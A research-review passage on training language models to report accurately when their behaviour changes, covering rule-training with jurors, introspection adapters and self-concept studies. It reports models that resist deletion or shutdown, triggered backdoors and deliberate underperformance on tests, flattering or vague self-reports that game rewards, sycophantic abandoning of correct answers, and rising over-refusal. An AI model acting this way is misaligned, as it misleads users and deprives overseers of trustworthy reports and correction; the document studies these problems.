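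Training used 756 requests from eight of ten categories. To test the result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests close to its boundary, some that the model should refuse under the rule and some that it should answer. Before training, the model refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training, which updates only the rules, the figure was 92%. The model answered 99% of the requests it should have answered, both before and after training. When the original rules were wrong, it was therefore almost always because they predicted refusals that didn't happen.

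The rise from 36% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. Gemini wrote different requests for each rule, so a model can score well by stating rules that cover only requests it is sure to refuse. After training, for example, one rule prohibited giving instructions for identity theft, and Gemini tested it by asking how to get a stranger's Social Security number.

A second test avoids this problem by using the same 400 borderline requests for every version of the model. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each request, with and without seeing the rule. Without the rule, it was right about 73% of the time, both before and after training. The simulatability gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81, which implies that the original rules lowered Gemini's accuracy to about 71% and the trained rules raised it to about 95%.

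The effect is large, but the rules need not be detailed to produce it. If the model answered most of the 400 requests, a rule that it rarely refuses would account for much of the gain.

### Rules that become accurate by becoming narrower

One request in the data asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and identify minority candidates who might not fit a university's traditional values. Before explanation training, the model's rule prohibited content that promotes discrimination, but the model offered to do the analysis, and no juror found its reply consistent with the rule. After training, the model still agreed to help, but its rule for this category prohibited only a few severe harms, such as instructions for making explosives, and all eight jurors found the reply consistent with it.

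The new rule is better in one sense, because it might prompt an auditor to check what the model does with discriminatory requests, while the old rule would have reassured her. But it doesn't mention that the model will sort applicants by background, so she has to infer the need to check from what the rule leaves out.

The scoring encourages this kind of rule. The jurors judge whether a reply complies with the rule, and a reply complies with any rule that doesn't forbid it. Pres and colleagues had wanted the jurors to estimate how likely each reply was under the rule, which would have penalised rules that allow almost anything. Their small models couldn't do this reliably, and they call the change their biggest limitation. (They had added the jury and the three-part question partly to stop the model settling on vague rules such as "be safe".)

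### Prompts on both sides of the boundary

A rule about when a model refuses can't be tested with requests that it always answers. Pres and colleagues had this problem when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which complies with nearly everything in their data. The jurors were almost unanimous from the start, and the reward rose to about the same level as Llama's. But the model's rules remained poor at predicting refusals and barely improved Gemini's predictions. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests near the boundary, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers, but they haven't yet tested this.

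The pushback model would have the same problem if all its training conversations came from the warm version of the product. The reports "I give way about half the time" and "I give way about half the time when my instructions ask for warmth" would fit those conversations equally well. Only conversations without the request for warmth would favour the second report. For the same reason, a developer who wants the model to mention claimed expertise needs objections from users who claim it and from users who don't, on questions of similar difficulty. If the users who claim expertise also ask harder questions, the model may learn to name difficulty as the condition instead.

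Refusal is also easier to check than pushback, because a rule can state that the model refuses or answers a type of request, and each reply either fits the rule or doesn't. The pushback model abandons 30% of its correct answers when users claim expertise, and no single reply can show that a stated rate is wrong. For pushback, a developer would do better to ask the model for its rate in each condition and score the answer with one of the proper scoring rules described earlier.

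### Changing the conduct instead of the rule

Behaviour training uses the same jury but updates the model's replies instead of the rules. In the example of the university applicants, the model then declined to single out candidates by background. A model could satisfy any jury by promising to refuse everything and then doing so. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule doesn't exclude, and they continued ordinary instruction training.

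The table compares the versions, including a mixed version that updated rules and replies together.

| Version | Refused when its rule required it | Simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | −0.09 |
| Explanation training | 92% | 0.81 |
| Mixed training | 91% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour training | 62% | −0.29 |

Behaviour training made the model safer but also more likely to refuse ordinary requests. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful reply fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, compared with 3.5% after mixed training. On harmless messages from real users, the refusal rate rose from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues describe this as a small shift, but users would surely notice it.

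The rules remained vague, so the replies moved toward what anyone would expect of a cautious assistant. Gemini could predict the refusals more accurately than before without reading any rule, and reading the rule made its predictions worse. A comparison model, trained without a stated rule to give replies it would itself endorse, did slightly better on the refusal test. Behaviour training therefore seems to be a reasonable way to improve how a model behaves, but a poor way to get an accurate account of when its behaviour changes.

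### When the labels go out of date

Self-CTRL compares each rule with the current model's behaviour. Counterfactual targets usually record how the model behaved before training, so they can become wrong if its behaviour changes during training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that these old targets can still teach a model to describe its current behaviour.

Qwen3-8B was trained to predict how its reply would change without a cue, such as a hint in an exam question or a role the user claimed. The labels came from the original model and were not updated during training. A penalty kept the model's ordinary replies close to the original ones, but some still shifted. Where the original and trained models behaved differently, the trained model's predictions matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.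 Without the penalty, the model's behaviour shifted further, and its predictions matched the original model better than the trained one.

Guo and colleagues think the labels have to agree with the model's current behaviour often enough throughout training. When they generated new labels at every step and deliberately made some wrong, the effect appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but not at 60%. However, it also appeared with labels from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen's own labels only 53% of the time, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. This result and an experiment with different learning rates count against their explanation, so the cause isn't settled.

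In a more practical test, Guo and colleagues trained the model on these labels and on warm, empathetic dialogue at the same time. The dialogue changed how the model responded to hints, and its predictions followed the change without new labels. This is encouraging for developers who want to make a model warmer and keep its self-reports up to date. But each model dealt with only one kind of cue, and they call the setting deliberately narrow.

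Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty with their much more varied questions. The model's behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions didn't improve. The penalty could still let a developer add self-report training after all other training, with little change to the finished model's behaviour.

### Learning from many models with planted behaviour

The methods described so far train a model on facts about itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead made hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, and trained each copy to show a known behaviour. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that attaches to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own planted behaviour. The adapter can't memorise one answer because it has to produce a different description for each copy.

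The planted behaviours ranged from harmless quirks to harmful habits. In one group of 100 copies, the behaviour appeared only under a trigger, either a type of task or a particular piece of text in the prompt. The label for each of these copies names both the trigger and the behaviour, so it is a conditional report. For some groups, the researchers included prompts with a false trigger and a normal reply, so the model has examples of when the behaviour should and should not appear.

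With the adapter attached, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model described behaviours absent from the adapter's training 77.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. These averages cover five kinds of behaviour, only one of which is triggered, so they don't show how often a model names the trigger. Two tests on models unlike those used in training suggest that the trigger is the harder part to describe.

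In the first, nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests only when the user encrypted them. For seven of the nine, the adapter's output revealed the missing refusals in at least one of five attempts. The overall success rate was 57.8%, but none of the descriptions mentioned encryption. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the encryption methods appeared by name only in users' messages during training, so the models had never learned to write about them.

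In the second, two models had learned to underperform on tests, one of them only on a single kind of test. With the adapter, they claimed some form of underperformance in 33.0% of replies but didn't describe their specific behaviour, so an auditor would learn that something was wrong without learning when to expect it. The auditor would also get false alarms, because models with other planted faults made the same claim in 15.8% of replies. If one model in ten underperforms on tests, one such reply raises the probability that a given model does so only to about 19%. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter often makes a model report behaviours from the adapter's training set when the model has none of them.

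It is also unclear whether the method would work on behaviour that nobody planted, such as the pushback model's response to warmth. Shenoy and colleagues argue that the models already contain the necessary information, because even a very small adapter draws out much of it. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training tends to leave unusual traces in a model's internal activity. They gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading that activity. All three had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none helped Opus predict how edits would change natural ones.

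### Conditions that nobody tried

Counterfactual targets exist only for edits that someone has tried. In the training data of Karvonen and colleagues, the agent tried about five to eight edits per behaviour, all based on its own guesses about the cause. If the pushback model also gives way more often when the system prompt shows a late-night time, the labels won't include this unless the agent happens to change the time.

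Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination. In the random-number function example, Gemma made the mistake 87% of the time when the inputs were named "max" and "min". Replacing only "max" with "a" cut this to about 17%, and replacing only "min" with "offset" cut it to about 7%. By changing the names separately as well as jointly, the agent found that the error depends mainly on the two together. Similarly, the pushback model's separate rates of giving way for claimed expertise and for the warm prompt don't determine its rate when both apply.

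Rare behaviour is missing for a different reason. Karvonen and colleagues investigated only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of replies to a prompt, because lower rates are hard to measure in small samples. That rule would exclude the pushback model's 5% rate in plain conversations. Self-CTRL also learns only from behaviour that appears in its samples, and Pres and colleagues haven't tested it on prompts written to provoke failures.

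Planting triggers avoids this problem, since the developer decides how often the trigger appears. But it covers only the kinds of trigger she thinks to plant.

A conditional report should state which conditions the developers varied. If the model says only "I give way more often when my instructions ask for warmth", the pharmacist might conclude that nothing else matters. "In tests that varied my instructions and the user's claimed expertise, both made me give way more often" is longer, but it implies nothing about untested conditions.

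## What happens when training rewards one stable self-image?

A self-report that lists the conditions under which the model was tested is long, and a developer may prefer one short sentence for every user, such as "I stand by correct answers." A model that describes its character the same way in every conversation has a stable *self-image*. Several common ways of scoring self-reports push a model toward this kind of fixed description, whether or not its behaviour is equally stable.

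### How a reward comes to favour one sentence

Suppose a human rater or another language model scores replies to "Do you give in to pushback?" using only the reply and what the developer wants the assistant to be like. "I stand by correct answers" fits what the developer wants better than "I abandon more than half of my correct answers when my instructions ask for warmth", so it will probably score higher, even when the instructions do ask for warmth and the second reply is true.

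Pres and colleagues trained a comparison model in roughly this way. Their jury normally read both the model's stated rule and its reply to a request. For the comparison model, the judge had to decide whether the rule accurately described how the model would respond, but it read only the request and the rule, so it had no reply to check the rule against. On requests kept out of training, the comparison model's rules and replies reached a consistency score of at most 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the model trained with jurors who read both.

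A developer might also reward agreement between self-reports, because an assistant that describes itself differently from one day to the next seems unreliable. Suppose the model answers "I stand by correct answers" with probability $p$ and "I sometimes give in" otherwise, and earns a point whenever two sampled answers agree. Its expected reward is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The behaviour rate doesn't appear in this formula, so a model that abandons 5% of its correct answers and one that abandons 95% can earn the same reward. The reward is highest when the model always gives the same answer, and training will strengthen whichever answer starts out above 50%. Since models tend to describe themselves favourably, that answer will usually be the flattering one.

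Using a single label for all settings has a similar effect, even with a proper scoring rule. The table gives expected Brier scores (lower is better) when 80% of objections come in plain conversations and 10% in each of the other two conditions.

| Report | Plain | Claimed expertise | Warm prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I never give in" | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.125 |
| "12.5% of the time", in every setting | 0.053 | 0.241 | 0.428 | 0.109 |
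| The true rate for each setting | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.248 | 0.084 |

Denying the fault altogether scores only 0.016 worse than reporting the correct average, so if the reward also includes a bonus of 0.02 for sounding dependable, the model does better by denying the fault. In plain conversations, denial scores slightly better even without the bonus, because 0% is closer to 5% than 12.5% is. For a true overall rate $r$, denial scores $r^2$ worse than reporting the average, so denying something that happens in 1% of conversations scores 0.0001 worse.

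Labels for each setting raise the penalty for denial to 0.041. The log score penalizes denial much more heavily. Under it, a model that reports 0.1% everywhere has a penalty of 0.86, compared with 0.38 for one that reports 12.5%.

### Steady reports that predict little

Ordinary post-training makes self-reports steadier, even when nobody rewards steadiness. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires, one on the Big Five traits and one on self-regulation, to six small base models and the post-trained version of each. Each model answered every item 27 times, under varied system prompts and temperatures. The post-trained models' answers varied 40% less than the base models' on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. The post-trained models also described themselves as more agreeable, more open and less anxious.

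The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in studies of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

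The 52% is a less serious problem than the small number of significant links. If models that call themselves agreeable reliably gave way less often, the link would differ from the human one, but an auditor could still use it. The small number of significant links may be partly due to the broad questions. A questionnaire on agreeableness has no question about whether the model will change its mind about a moral dilemma, so the compatibility principle would lead us to expect a weak link.

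A second experiment by Han and colleagues is harder to explain away. They prompted the models to take on an agreeable persona and measured how well each test detected it. With the other trait scores held equal, each standard deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by about 50. For the sycophancy score, the multiplier was about 1.03. The effect on sycophancy was statistically significant under at least one wording of the persona, but it was still far smaller than the effect on the questionnaire.

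The steadier questionnaire answers may partly reflect the loss of variety that post-training seems to cause on other topics too.

### Rules too vague to be wrong

Even when a reward compares self-reports with behaviour, a model can keep one self-image by making it vague. Pres and colleagues' models, for example, often settled on the rule "be safe". That rule may be accurate if the model's own idea of safety decides what counts as safe, but it doesn't help an auditor predict when the model will do something she would call unsafe.

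The same thing can happen in the pushback example. Suppose jurors judge whether each reply complies with the model's stated rule, and the rule is "I respond thoughtfully when people disagree with me." Replies that keep the answer and replies that change it both comply, since a thoughtful assistant is open to correction, so the rule scores close to 100% in all three conditions. A more informative rule, "I keep correct answers unless my instructions ask for warmth, and then I give them up", would match the model's replies 95%, 70% and 55% of the time. With the weights above, that averages 88.5%, so the less informative rule earns a higher reward.

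Pres and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how they first asked the question. They took their principles from a published specification, and these ranged from "minimizing harm" to much narrower rules, so one general answer could fit many of them. They replaced the overlapping principles with ten separate categories and asked for specific criteria.

These changes stopped the vaguest answers, but the model could still make a rule fit by narrowing it, as with the university applicants. In another case, it wrote a policy giving an AI assistant "ultimate control" over a software company's priorities. Its trained rule prohibited only instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide methods and physical harm. All eight jurors approved, even though they had been told to reject any rule that addressed a different topic from the request.

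Simulatability gain would give "I respond thoughtfully" no credit, because the rule wouldn't change an outsider's forecast of the next conversation.

### An inner life written in by training

Some self-reports can't be checked against how often a model behaves in a certain way. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, studied such reports with a 48-item questionnaire made for language models. One scale covers warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning, which the researchers call the "permitted inner life". Its items include "even little things can make me happy". The other scale covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power.

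They gave the questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, including 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. Agreement with the warm items rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose for all 11 organisations that made the models. Agreement with the items on distress and flaws changed little on average, but for some models it rose or fell by about 0.4. For one Qwen model it fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Among post-trained models, larger ones tended to agree with these items less (a correlation of −0.42), whereas size made almost no difference among base models.

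A model with a low score may still be able to produce the content. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter that agreed least with the distress items averaged 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore interpret self-reports mainly as policies that training has shaped. They say their results have no bearing on whether any model has experiences, and they leave open whether training that suppresses these statements also changes other behaviour.

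Some of the rise in warm answers may come from the chat format, because post-trained models answered in a chat while base models could only fill in a number. The link with size doesn't depend on that comparison, but the researchers found it during the analysis and hadn't predicted it.

The second scale matters more for pushback because it includes admitting flaws. Post-training may discourage admissions such as "I sometimes abandon a correct answer" in the larger models that most people use. This is only a plausible extension, because the items come from questionnaires for people and don't mention sycophancy. If it holds, a developer who wants a model to report a 55% failure rate will be training against a tendency that earlier training created.

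### Choices that follow the self-description

Training a self-image can also change what a model chooses. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained different versions of five open models to identify with the weight file, the process now running, the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" refers to and when that self would end. They filtered out any statement of a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the dialogues contained no examples of a model protecting itself.

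They then asked each version to approve or reject a proposal to end one of the five things without affecting task performance. The table shows how much more often the versions rejected a proposal to end what they had learned to call "I" than the untrained models did.

| "I" refers to | Proposal | Change in rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Delete every copy of these parameters | +45 points |
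| The running process | End it and start a new one | +52 points |
| The model family | Retire the whole series | +27 points |
| The goal | Replace it with another | +8 points |
| The preferences | Replace them with others | +24 points |

The effect was fairly specific. Of the 20 changes in response to proposals aimed at something else, 14 were decreases, so the training didn't simply make the models resist change. The effect also spread to questions the dialogues never raised. Untrained models approved making an unneeded copy of their own deployment 15% of the time, compared with 42% to 53% for the versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once.

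These results are choices between labelled options in imagined scenarios, so they are closer to self-reports than to a model's handling of a real objection. Hao and Ho acknowledge this and add that they trained each version only once. Even so, their results are consistent with those of Han and colleagues, whose persona prompts hardly affected behaviour. Hao and Ho changed the parameters instead of the prompt, and their scenarios concerned exactly what the training had described, whereas Han and colleagues used a broad trait and a loosely related task.

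A developer who trains a model to say "I stand by correct answers" may therefore make it somewhat more likely to stand by them, which would be welcome. But the size of the change is unpredictable, and the example of copying suggests that a self-description can have effects it doesn't mention. The developer needs to measure the rates again after any training of this kind, even if the training data contain no conversations with pushback.

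### The case for a stable character

Developers have reasons unrelated to flattery for wanting a model to have a stable character, and one is predictability. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's specification as a public framework for how its models should behave, which people outside the company can read and understand. Publishing a standard also lets anyone notice when a model departs from it. If a specification says that a model should stick to its correct answers and a pharmacist finds that it doesn't, she has found a fault. She couldn't identify that fault from a table of measured rates, because the table sets no standard.

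Another reason is resistance to manipulation. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company says that clear rules make a model harder to talk into bad behaviour and make violations easier to spot. Anthropic still prefers good judgement to strict rules in most cases, and accepts some loss of predictability. It also writes that a model's sense of self and psychological security may affect its integrity, judgement and safety, and hopes that Claude will interpret itself in ways that keep it "stable and existentially secure" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*).

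Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow behaviour has broader effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first. Hao and Ho offer some support for this argument, though the effect they found runs in the opposite direction, from self-description to choices. They add that some self-conception will form during training anyway, so a developer who declines to specify one leaves it to chance.

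Probably the strongest reason to reward one stable self-image is that a self-description can work as a goal. Anthropic says its constitution has to be both a statement of ideals and material for training future models to become what it describes. Used this way, the description is supposed to be ahead of the model's behaviour. Pres and colleagues used behaviour training to adjust a model's replies to fit its stated rules, which shows that the approach can work. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) lists telling the truth without being unkind as an admirable trait, and a model with that trait would stick to a correct dose under the warm prompt too.

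Some critics object to the kind of self developers describe. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* points out that the constitution attributes to Claude a sense of self, discomfort and wellbeing. Taken with the two-process study, this objection implies that if a document used in training describes an inner life, a later model's report of that inner life is poor evidence that it exists.

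### When a stable description is accurate

None of these arguments requires a model to present its intended character as a description of how it actually behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models don't yet fully reflect the document, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's specification a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. But a user who reads "I stand by correct answers" in a chat doesn't see these caveats or tests.

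The sentence can become accurate if the developer changes the behaviour in every setting where the model will say it. Suppose she trains the pushback model only on plain conversations, and the rate at which it abandons correct answers there falls from 5% to 1%. In a test on plain conversations, the sentence would now match the model's behaviour 99 times in 100, but the warm version would still abandon 55% of its correct answers. The overall rate would be 9.3%. If she instead trains in all three settings until every rate is 5%, the overall rate is also 5%, and the same short sentence is about equally accurate for every user.

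Testing whether a model resists manipulation means comparing its behaviour across settings that someone can change at will, such as whether the user claims to be a doctor. If the rate of a behaviour stays about the same across such claims, that is good evidence of a stable character. An unchanging self-description is not good evidence, because a manipulated model can keep repeating it.

An assistant that weighs arguments should change its mind more often when experts bring better ones, so its total rate of changed answers may differ between users while its values stay the same. But the table of rates counts only answers that were correct, so the 30% and 55% are failures under any interpretation of the intended character.

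Until the behaviour has passed tests in the settings that matter, the model can present the sentence as an aim and also say how it actually behaves. The aim gives the developer a standard to train toward, and the description of actual behaviour gives the pharmacist a reason to check a reference book.

### When qualifications stop helping

Qualifications can also make a self-description less useful. "My behaviour depends on context" is true of every language model, so it doesn't help predict what a particular model will do. A model that learned to give this answer to every question about itself would be as uninformative as one that answers "be safe". Anthropic warns against helpfulness of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind, and a self-report can fail users in the same way. A pharmacist who has to read eight conditions before learning whether to trust a dose may well ignore all of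 them.

The earlier comparison of short reports helps show which qualifications to keep. Mentioning warmth halved the typical error, so it is clearly worth including. Mentioning expertise barely reduced the error, though a developer might keep it for a product whose users are mostly pharmacists.

A qualified self-description can also become an excuse not to fix the behaviour. A description such as "I may give way when my instructions ask for warmth" could lead a company to treat the 55% rate as a known feature. This is harder if the description states the aim next to the rate, because the rate is then a failure to meet that aim.

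If a model's statements about itself can shift its choices, training it on hundreds of examples of "I abandon more than half of my correct answers when asked to be warm" might make that fault more persistent. Hao and Ho didn't test descriptions of faults, and the behaviour drift that Blandfort and Pawar measured involved a tendency to answer "Yes", so it is unknown whether this training would make the model give in to pushback more or less often, if it has any effect. A developer could test this by training one copy of the model on the accurate report and another on the report with the aim attached, then comparing both copies with the original in all three conditions.
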